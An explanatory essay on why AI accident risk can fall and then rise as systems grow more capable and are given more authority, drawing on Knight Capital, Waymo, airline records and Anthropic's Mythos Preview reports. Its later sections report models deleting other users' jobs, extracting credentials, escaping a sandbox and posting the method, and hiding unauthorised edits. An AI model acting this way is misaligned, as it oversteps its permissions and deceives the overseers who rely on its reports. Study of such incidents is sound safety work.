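# AI accidents and capability: why accident risk can fall and then return as systems improve

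## What an AI accident is and what accident risk is made of

An AI accident is harm caused by an artificial intelligence system that neither its users, its developers, nor the system itself intended. Such accidents already happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

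Some people think the main danger of AI is larger events like these, not systems that turn against their makers. Better systems make fewer mistakes at any given task, which could reduce accident risk. But people also give better systems harder tasks and control of more money and machinery, and supervise them less, so the risk could fall for a while and then rise again. Whether it does depends on several quantities that people often fail to distinguish when they call AI "safer" or "more powerful".

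### Accidents, misuse, hostile intent and structural harm

Writers on AI risk used to divide it into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued for a third category, structural harm, in which no single act is at fault. Misuse is harm that a person intends, as when someone fakes a video of a politician to disrupt an election. The paper's standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Its example of structural harm is the European railways before the First World War. Their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and on one reading of the history this helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended.

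Misuse, accidents and structural harm differ in what would have prevented them. A change in one person's motives or access would have prevented misuse, and a more careful or more competent engineer would have prevented an accident. With structural harm, the risk would have been about the same even if one person had behaved differently.

Real cases mix these categories. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Nobody wanted a death, so this was an accident, but it had structural causes.

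The 2019 division has no separate category for hostile intent, where the system itself pursues an aim against the people who oversee it. A later scheme from Google DeepMind does, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and summarises the driver of misalignment as "the AI is an adversary". In this scheme, a mistake is a short run of outputs that causes harm the system did not know about. The paper's example is an AI agent running a power grid that does not know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout.

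Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly here. They count a harm as misalignment if the reason for it lies somewhere in the system or its training, and as a mistake if the reason lies outside, as when a chatbot jokes about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. By this standard, a loan-scoring program with a statistical bias against a minority is misaligned. But such a program has no aim against its overseers, so under the definition used here its harm is an accident, provided that nobody wanted the bias.

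Other writers define accidents differently. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, use "accident" for anything an AI system does that no person intends, including deceiving people in pursuit of its own goals. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, a guide to handing tasks to AI systems, separates "accident" from "defection". In its worked example, a program that summarises research misrepresents a finding. The guide lists this error under both headings, once as a misunderstanding and once as strategy, with $5,000 of damage in each case. The two may look identical from the outside, and people dispute whether accident and intent can be separated so clearly. In the forum discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligence between them.

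### Capability, reliability and authority

A bookkeeper at a small firm can prepare the year-end accounts, which is difficult work. This is her capability. About one week in twenty, she swaps two digits in an invoice, even though she can easily do the task correctly. This is a matter of her reliability. Her authority is what she may do without asking the owner, such as paying bills of up to $500. The owner can raise that limit to $50,000 without any change in her skill.

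The same terms apply to AI systems. Capability is how difficult a task the system can complete at its best. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds at what it is able to do. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of capability. For one of their measures, they run an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) many times on the same task, take its success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The score measures only how consistent the outcomes are from run to run, so it is one part of reliability as defined here, which also requires the outcomes to be correct.

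Authority is what the system may do, and has the means to do, without asking. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, rates capability and permission on separate five-level scales. At the lowest level of permission, an agent does one bounded task when a person calls it. At the third, it carries out several steps under supervision, and each action needs a safeguard, such as a person's approval or a way to reverse it. At the fifth, the agent makes decisions within policies that people set in advance. An agent's capability limits how much permission it makes sense to give, but a firm can still tightly restrict a very capable agent or let a weaker one act freely in a narrow area. The consequences of an error matter too. Zheng and colleagues point out that a firm can undo a change to its source code but not a command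 to an industrial chemical process.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also treats autonomy as a design choice. It describes five versions of one agent handling the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The user does less in each successive version, while the agent's abilities stay the same.

### From a single decision to accident risk

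Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure, F, in which the system gets the decision wrong. P(H|F,A) is the probability that harm, H, follows a failure at a given level of automation, A. E[S|H] is the average severity, S, of the harm when it occurs.

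Srivastava and Sah score the level of automation from 0 to 1, based on three ratings: how far the system decides by itself, how hard it is for a person to override it, and how slowly people notice failures. They take the highest of the three, reasoning that one open path to harm is enough. If every failed output that takes effect does harm, the middle factor, P(H|F,A), is the share of failed outputs that nobody stops in time. Many uncorrected errors do no harm, but we can count those as errors of zero severity and still use the same sum.

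Loss occurs only when there is harm, so the expected loss is the probability of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. If only failures lead to harm, the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that a failure causes harm. This second condition limits the formula to accidents, because systems can also do harm while working correctly, as when a forger uses an image generator or when railways carried troops to war in 1914.

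Srivastava and Sah illustrate the sum with an invented lender that uses AI to assess 1,000 credit applications a month.

| | Little human review | Human review above $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Share of failures that get through | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Average loss when harm occurs | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per application | $1,275 | $225 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

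The AI model is equally good in both columns. Only the checking differs, and it removes about 82 percent of the expected loss. The last row multiplies by the number of decisions, which turns expected loss per decision into accident risk:

accident risk over a period = number of actions × error rate × share of errors not stopped × severity

Capability affects accident risk only through these four factors, and it may push them in different directions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes a similar point, describing capabilities as sources of risk and "not risks in themselves". A system of modest ability can do great harm if enough people use it or if it is deployed somewhere critical, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

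The average in the severity term can hide rare, very large losses. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. An average of $50,000 could mean that every incident costs $50,000, or that one in a thousand costs $50 million and the others cost nothing. A lender might survive the first pattern but not the second. Rabanser and colleagues also multiply the probability of a violation by its severity, following Kaplan and Garrick (1981). They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide the rare disasters.

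The formula also assumes that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation, so that P(F|A) = P(F). This is plausible where one team builds and tests a model and a separate team later decides how much to let it do. It is wrong if a firm tests a system harder because nobody will be checking its work, or if an automated system handles so many more cases that it meets unusual ones a slower process would never have reached. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether severity also depends on automation, for instance because people automate high-stakes work first. It may well do so with agents, since one error can lead to several more before anybody notices. The multiplication still works if the factors are linked, but changing one factor while holding the others fixed then gives the wrong result.

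### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to a real loss at the American stockbroker Knight Capital. The software involved, SMARS, was a conventional order router rather than AI in the current sense, but it acted fast and without human approval, which is what matters for the formula. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence of events.

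SMARS still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much of a customer's order had already gone through, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the flag that used to turn Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no second person checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

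Knight had some supervision in place. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen lagged under the volume. While the system was still trading, technicians looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

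The case is one of the best illustrations of how the factors combine. Missing one server was a small error, but almost nothing kept it from affecting the market, and the losses grew by the minute. As the SEC put it, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million, the automation level at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million. They write $440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, and infer that P(F), the probability of failure, was about 0.98 for each deployment of new software.

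A single event cannot establish that. The formula gives an expected loss, the average over many deployments, and $440 million is what one deployment happened to cost. If only one deployment in a hundred went wrong in this way, the expected loss would be $4.4 million per deployment. The failure itself would still look exactly like 1 August 2012, so that day's loss is consistent with almost any probability above zero.

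The inputs are also unreliable. The 0.9 is the automation level, used as the share of failures that get through, but in the credit example the same level of automation has a share of 0.85. The SEC puts the loss at more than $460 million, and using that figure in the same calculation gives a probability of failure of about 1.02, which is impossible.

Srivastava and Sah estimate that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Both figures rest on assumed values, so they illustrate the formula but are weak evidence about Knight. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after the market opened. Estimating a real failure rate from two incidents in ten months would require knowing how many times Knight had deployed software without trouble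 and how many errors somebody had caught in time. Srivastava and Sah call for such records in their plans for future research. They also concede that heavy automation may have made Knight less inclined to test, in which case the independence assumption fails in their main example.

### Harm per action and total harm

Safety improvements are usually expressed as rates, which makes it easy to overlook the number of actions. Total deaths can rise while the rate falls, as happened with US road traffic. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), Americans drove about 100 million miles in 1900 and 36 people died, a rate of 36 deaths per 100 million miles. By 1904 the rate had fallen to 22.93, but people were driving seven and a half times as far, and 172 died. For 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimates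 of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.20, one-thirtieth of the 1900 rate, and a total of 39,345 deaths, about a thousand times the 1900 total.

The same could happen to the invented lender. If a better model halved its failure rate to 0.015, the expected loss per application with little human review would drop from $1,275 to about $638. If that improvement led the lender to put three times as many applications through the system, its monthly loss would rise from $1.275 million to about $1.9 million.

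Someone deciding whether to get into a car needs to know the risk per mile, while a hospital planning its emergency department needs to know the total number of accidents. Risk per action can fall while the total rises, so people who disagree about whether AI is getting safer are sometimes using different figures. A rising total doesn't prove that the extra use isn't worthwhile, because the extra miles and loans have benefits too.

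### Relations that change direction, and what a limit presumes

A relationship between two quantities is monotone if, as one increases, the other never reverses direction. For example, a heavier parcel never costs less to post. A relationship that does reverse is non-monotone, as the early road death rate was over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 36 in 1900 to 22.93 in 1904, then rose to 40.35 in 1907. Extending the trend from the first five years would have badly underestimated the rate over the next three.

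Guest and colleagues describe a relation of this kind for AI, which they call the "dangerous valley". Their horizontal axis is alignment, the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended, rather than capability. Even a purely self-interested developer will not release a very badly aligned system, so such a system does little harm. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to release. A system between these extremes can be aligned well enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but still be too risky for everyone else. Improving alignment from a very low level can therefore raise the risk to society before further improvement lowers it.

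An upper capability limit, a level of capability above which nobody may build or use a system, normally presumes that accident risk keeps rising with capability. A weight limit on a bridge makes sense for the same reason: every lorry above the limit strains the bridge more than every lorry below it. If heavier lorries strained the bridge less, the limit would exclude the wrong ones. If the strain first fell with weight and then rose, the limit would keep out the dangerous heavy lorries but still allow the dangerous light ones to cross.

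AI companies already use a milder version of the idea, the capability threshold, which is a level of capability at which extra safety measures become necessary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the most common approach in the companies' safety frameworks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives one reason for using it, that capability is easier to evaluate than risk, but calls capability only "an imperfect proxy for risk".

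How well capability serves as a proxy for risk depends on the kind of harm. A more capable system is, other things being equal, more help to an attacker, so it is easy to presume that misuse risk rises with capability. The same presumption needs an argument for accidents, because greater capability may lower the error rate while raising the number of actions, the share of errors that nobody stops, and the severity of those errors.

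## The view that more capable systems have fewer accidents

An accident is an outcome that no person intended and the AI system was not aiming for, so it must result from an error in what the system detected, the information it had or the decision it made. A driverless car may mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, a medical program may lack information about a patient's allergy, or a trading agent may underestimate how far its own orders will move the price. A more capable system detects more, has more information and makes better decisions, so it should make fewer errors on any given task. It may also detect some of its errors in time to correct them.

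Accidents are also easy to see. A crash leaves a wreck, and a customer whose database is deleted will complain, so developers can find the cause and correct it. One correction can reach every copy of the system. Developers who don't make these corrections will face damages, higher insurance premiums and lost customers. Insurers already have a crash record for driverless cars, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) deals with how to set premiums from it. On this view, even a firm that cares only about money will keep making its systems safer.

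The argument is strongest for accidents that are frequent, fairly small and easy to trace. Greater capability doesn't help much if nobody recorded a fact the system needs. Some errors stay hidden for years, and if a program wrongly turns someone down for a loan, that person may never learn of the mistake. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a firm is worth, because a firm worth $100 million has no more to lose from a $1 billion accident than from a $100 million one.

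### Why Google DeepMind leaves mistakes to ordinary engineering

Shah and colleagues accept much of this argument in their paper on Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that matches the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and write that a major part of the remedy is "simply to make AI systems more capable".

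Under their definition, an AI system makes a mistake only if it doesn't know about the harm and the user didn't ask for it. The outputs must also come within a short enough period that the surrounding circumstances stay roughly the same, which separates mistakes from structural harm. In one example, an AI system took a joke for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

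The paper is about severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. Shah and colleagues think a mistake is unlikely to cause such harm by itself, because it involves no adversary. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes. Existing defences against attackers should stop mistakes too. Shah and colleagues therefore judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper.

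This claim is narrower than "capable systems are safe". Shah and colleagues admit that safety engineering's good record partly reflects their high bar for severe harm. Their confidence also depends on people continuing to take the usual precautions. They expect the potential harm from mistakes to increase as systems act more in the world, often without context that a person would have. Hospital staff, for instance, often pass on important information by word of mouth, which a system that reads only the digital records will miss.

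The paper describes two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. An AI system doing scientific research might develop something like mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, without understanding the danger. Armed forces might deploy unreliable systems because they fear falling behind a rival. When capability alone doesn't give developers enough assurance, the paper recommends keeping AI out of extreme-stakes decisions, using a "shield" that checks each action before the system carries it out, and testing in settings where the stakes rise gradually. Engineers used a shield, among other methods, for an AI system that cooled data centres.

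This conclusion may not apply to accidents in general. The category of mistakes it covers leaves out some accidents, probably including the one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a database against instructions. The argument about defences against attackers is also weaker than it looks, because many such defences keep out people who lack permission, and Knight Capital's order router had permission to trade.

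### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for the argument from competence comes from driverless cars. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service with nobody at the wheel, although its cars can ask remote staff for information in unusual situations. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

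| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, this comes to 841 fewer injury crashes than the baseline predicts.

To build the baseline, Waymo takes police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road being compared, which leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven limited miles so far. Some districts have more crashes than others, so the baseline gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

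Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles adds one crashed vehicle and 100 miles to Waymo's record, which is the same rate. Counting the human collision as a single crash would make the human drivers look twice as safe as Waymo.

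The correction for unreported crashes is a rough national figure, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The airbag comparison doesn't use this correction, and it also shows Waymo's rate to be 82 percent lower.

The choice of place matters more. The injury rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Los Angeles (65 percent) mostly because the human baselines differ.

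The types of crash also fit the argument. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 169 and 88. Avoiding a crash at an intersection depends on perception and judgment, but a driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind, and Waymo's count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

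The baseline is an average over all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo also hasn't yet driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths alone. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three people would have died over that distance.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although its researchers published the methods in a peer-reviewed journal and anyone can download the data. The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, and judged which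 of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81 percent reduction, very close to Waymo's figure. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

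The IIHS study tests Waymo's methods more than its raw data, because both the crash reports and the mileage come from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. Its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but the mix of crash types doesn't show how often crashes happen. IIHS president David Harkey said the present data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

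I find it hard to fault the conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than people do on these streets.

The argument from competence also requires that a better system crash less than a worse one. Waymo's figures don't test this, because they compare its system with people and pool the crashes of all its software versions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises an early study by Waymo researchers that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, close to the current 82 percent. The cities and the method have changed since then, so the two figures can't show whether the cars improved.

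Cheap driverless taxis could also lead people to travel more. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent before crashes increased, but that calculation is wrong. If Waymo's cars have 18 percent of the human injury rate, the total distance of the trips they take over from human drivers would have to grow to about 5.6 times its original length to cause as many injury crashes as before. But a trip that nobody would otherwise have made adds some risk, however good the car is.

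### The airline record

Airlines have a much longer record, and it shows accident rates falling over time. According to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*, American carriers had 1.769 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1965 and 0.159 in 2010. The fatal accident rate fell from 0.192 to 0.006.

Accident rates per flight hour somewhat overstate the improvement, because flights have become longer. The table gives the number of flights only from 1980, and fatal accidents are so rare that rates are more reliable when pooled over several years. The fatal accident rate fell 63 percent, from 0.48 per million flights in 1990–1996 to 0.18 in 2004–2010. The rate for all accidents fell only 11 percent, from 3.3 to 2.9. The comparison is rough, because the category expanded in 1997 to include smaller aircraft.

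Worldwide figures show a similar pattern. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades and finds that the accident rate per flight fell by 35 percent and the fatal accident rate by 60 percent. Many of the remaining accidents are minor. Ten of the 36 on Boeing's list for 2025 were tail strikes, in which the tail hits the runway, and none injured anyone. Much of the improvement therefore came from preventing the worst accidents or making them survivable, and less from preventing accidents altogether.

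Boeing, which makes many of these aircraft, omits Air India Flight 171 from its 2025 list because an international review group had not yet decided how to classify the crash. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, reports that fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million flights in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 over the same period because a single accident killed 260 people.

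It is hard to say how much of the long decline in airline accidents is due to more capable machines. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives much of the credit to the technology in each new generation of aircraft. ICAO credits decades of work by governments and the industry to learn from accidents and strengthen oversight. The airline record supports learning from visible accidents as an explanation at least as strongly as it supports greater capability.

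### When the task changes

The main objection to both records is that the task stayed much the same while performance improved. An airliner in 2010 did roughly the same job as one in 1965. Waymo has added cities, and its low injury rate has held up in them, but analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. When a better general-purpose AI model comes out, however, people give it work they would not have trusted to the old one.

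Suppose a firm uses a model to process invoices, and it gets 1 percent of them wrong. A new model gets only 0.2 percent of invoices wrong. It also gets 3 percent of contracts wrong, compared with 20 percent for the old model, which the firm never used for contracts. The new model is better at both tasks, but if the firm gives it equal numbers of invoices and contracts, its overall error rate is 1.6 percent, higher than the old model's 1 percent on invoices alone. An error in a contract probably also costs more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), also warned against inferring from a good record that smarter systems are safer, but his concern was what a system might intend.

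Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody has to give a better model new work. Regulators and operators can keep the task fixed, as they do with driverless cars. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A firm could likewise let a model read invoices but give it no access to contracts.

For this to work, somebody has to describe the task precisely enough to tell when a system has left it, which is fairly easy with a road map and much harder with a text assistant that answers any request. Somebody also has to check again whenever the system or the task changes. Waymo evaluates each new software release before putting it on the road, but a firm that rents a general-purpose model may have no such process and may not notice when its staff start using the model for other tasks.

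Regulators would need to know how often people use a system for each task as well as how often it fails, and the IIHS study found that the federal government does not collect this information even for driverless cars. They would also need enough inspectors. ICAO audits whether countries have the laws, staff and systems to oversee aviation, and the average score in 2025 was 69 percent. The weakest areas included keeping enough qualified technical staff and resolving safety problems that inspectors had already found, even though the industry has decades of practice.

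Holding the task fixed also costs money. A firm that uses a better model only for invoices gets fewer invoice errors, but it gives up the contract work, which may be why it wanted the better model. If its competitors accept the extra risk, it will be under pressure to do the same.

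## The view that accident risk returns as systems are trusted with more

Many people doubt that firms will keep a better system to its old tasks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A more capable system makes fewer errors at any given task.
2. Because of this, people give it harder tasks, more authority and less supervision.
3. Harder tasks bring back some of the errors, more authority makes each error more harmful, and less supervision lets more errors through.
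4. Together, these changes outweigh the fall in errors at any given task.
5. Therefore, accident risk rises.

Few people dispute that better systems make fewer errors at a given task. It is harder to tell whether that improvement outweighs the risk added by trusting the systems with more, and the answer may vary by firm.

Suppose a firm's AI agent takes 1,000 actions a month and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Staff catch 90 percent of the errors, and each one they miss costs $1,000, so the expected loss is $2,000 a month. A new agent gets only 0.2 percent of its actions wrong, even on harder work. The firm triples the number of actions, catches only 60 percent of the errors, and lets the agent into accounts where a missed error costs $5,000. The expected loss is now $12,000 a month. The error rate fell by a factor of 10, but the number of actions, the share of errors missed and the cost of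 each missed error grew by factors of 3, 4 and 5, together a factor of 60. If the firm had only tripled the number of actions, the loss would have fallen to $600.

Nobody in this example needs to be careless, because the extra work may earn the firm far more than the extra $10,000 a month it loses. Risk compensation, which means using something more dangerously because it has become safer, is one way accident risk could return. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point about wider use.

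### Claude Mythos Preview and the mountain guide

The best-known statement of this view comes from the AI company Anthropic. In April 2026 it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, says that it is the best-aligned model the company has released and that it probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any.

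Anthropic explains this view by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A novice guide may be careless, but clients hire novices only for easy climbs. A seasoned guide is more careful, but clients hire one for harder climbs, which can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountain. They may therefore be in more danger than a novice's clients.

According to Anthropic, greater capability adds to the risk in three ways. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, and this model is exceptionally skilled at getting past computer security. It also tends to use methods that an ordinary user would not think of, so someone glancing at its work is less likely to notice a problem. And because it works well alone and with powerful tools, its users have a reason to watch it less. Anthropic reports that as the model proved reliable, its own staff used it more broadly, often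 gave it more access and checked in with it less often.

The first of these effects makes accidents more severe, and the other two raise the share of errors that nobody stops. Those two also compound. If staff review half as many actions as before, and are half as likely to recognise an error in the actions they review, they stop only a quarter as many errors.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that the climbing comparison presents the risk as something a client agrees to with a trusted human expert. They think AI is more like the engine of an airliner, with the public as passengers who cannot simply opt out. Accident risk could still return in this case, because a better engine could lead an airline to fly longer and riskier routes. But an AI accident may harm people who never asked the system to do anything,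 whereas a climber accepts the danger in return for the climb.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic built a test of destructive behaviour for Mythos Preview, in which a second AI model simulates the computer system. Mythos Preview is partway through a difficult task, under time pressure and unable to reach a person, and the easiest way to finish would damage something it has no authority to touch. The final version acted destructively in 0.3 percent of cases. In another 0.5 percent it was ineffective, for example because it gave up without properly looking for a safe alternative.

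The company shows the results for older models only in a chart. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary, gives the chart's total failure rates as 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. These totals include the ineffective attempts, so the fall in destructive actions alone may have been larger or smaller.

A second test used real sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut each session off just before that action and let a model choose what to do next. According to the same summary, Opus 4.6 chose a destructive action 40 to 48 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 18 to 25 percent. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because every session came from a case that had already gone wrong. Anthropic also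 warns that the gap between the two models depends heavily on which model's sessions the researchers start from.

Both are tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to act in a given situation. On every such test, Anthropic found that all the versions of Mythos Preview it had used looked safer than Opus 4.6. Yet when its staff used the model for real work, they saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. The company admits it did not know how risky those versions were when it first gave them to staff.

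Some of the incidents were plain accidents. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs on the server, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, an employee asked for help with some code, and the model posted the result on a public web page against the employee's wishes. The final version still very rarely made a milder form of this mistake, using services that create web pages outsiders can open to show confidential material to a colleague.

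The propensity tests missed the danger because they measure behaviour in a fixed situation, and staff kept changing the situation in which the model worked. Anthropic's automated tests also did not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers where the incidents happened. The company checked the model for 24 hours before first releasing it to staff, but the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in such a short review.

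This is good evidence that a model can do better on safety tests and still cause new kinds of trouble, but weaker evidence that total harm went up. Anthropic does not give a matching count of incidents for Opus 4.6, or say how much more work Mythos Preview did. Staff may also have found more incidents because they were looking harder. Anthropic says in a companion report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), that its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6.

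The company's explanations also differ slightly. In one passage of the system card, it attributes the risk to greater capability and new uses, "rather than to any regression" in alignment. In another, it attributes the higher rate of incidents mainly to wider use, but partly to somewhat worse behaviour in earlier versions. If the second account is right, part of the increase came from worse behaviour that training later corrected.

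Estimates of how much use would have to grow to cancel the improvement depend heavily on the choice of test. If errors in real work fell tenfold between Opus 4.6 and the final Mythos Preview, as total failures did in the simulated test, the other factors would have to grow more than tenfold for total harm to rise. If errors only halved, as in the replayed sessions, the other factors would only have to slightly more than double. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this.

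Later models also cast some doubt on the idea that behaviour improves steadily with capability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, the model was the most capable the company had trained, but it did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on tests of behaviour and still sometimes acted recklessly. Claude Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview, but its *System Card* (2026) reports similar results on most measures of alignment. The pattern of low but rising risk does appear again in the cheaper Sonnet line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

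### Whether these incidents were accidents

Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview poses its greatest alignment-related risk is not an estimate of accident risk. Alignment risk is broader, covering harm from "misaligned internal drives" as well as from misunderstandings of what a user wants, and only the misunderstandings are clearly accidents. The *Alignment Risk Update*, which rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", also explicitly leaves out "honest mistakes".

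The incidents are also mixed, and some are not clearly accidents. In one, an early version of the model found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the edits out of the change record. This is hard to call an accident because the concealment was deliberate. Anthropic found such cover-ups in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions with early versions, and no clear case in the final version. In another incident, which is harder to classify, a simulated user in a test told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

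Many of the other incidents look like recklessness, in which a system continues despite signs of danger but isn't trying to cause harm, like a driver who sees ice on the road and doesn't slow down. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of another program. Researchers found patterns in its internal activity that they associate with security risks, but no clear evidence that it considered its actions wrong.

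An experiment on an early version also suggests a lack of care. When researchers strengthened internal patterns linked to caution and perfectionism, the model stopped to think more often and took fewer destructive actions. Strengthening patterns linked to feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

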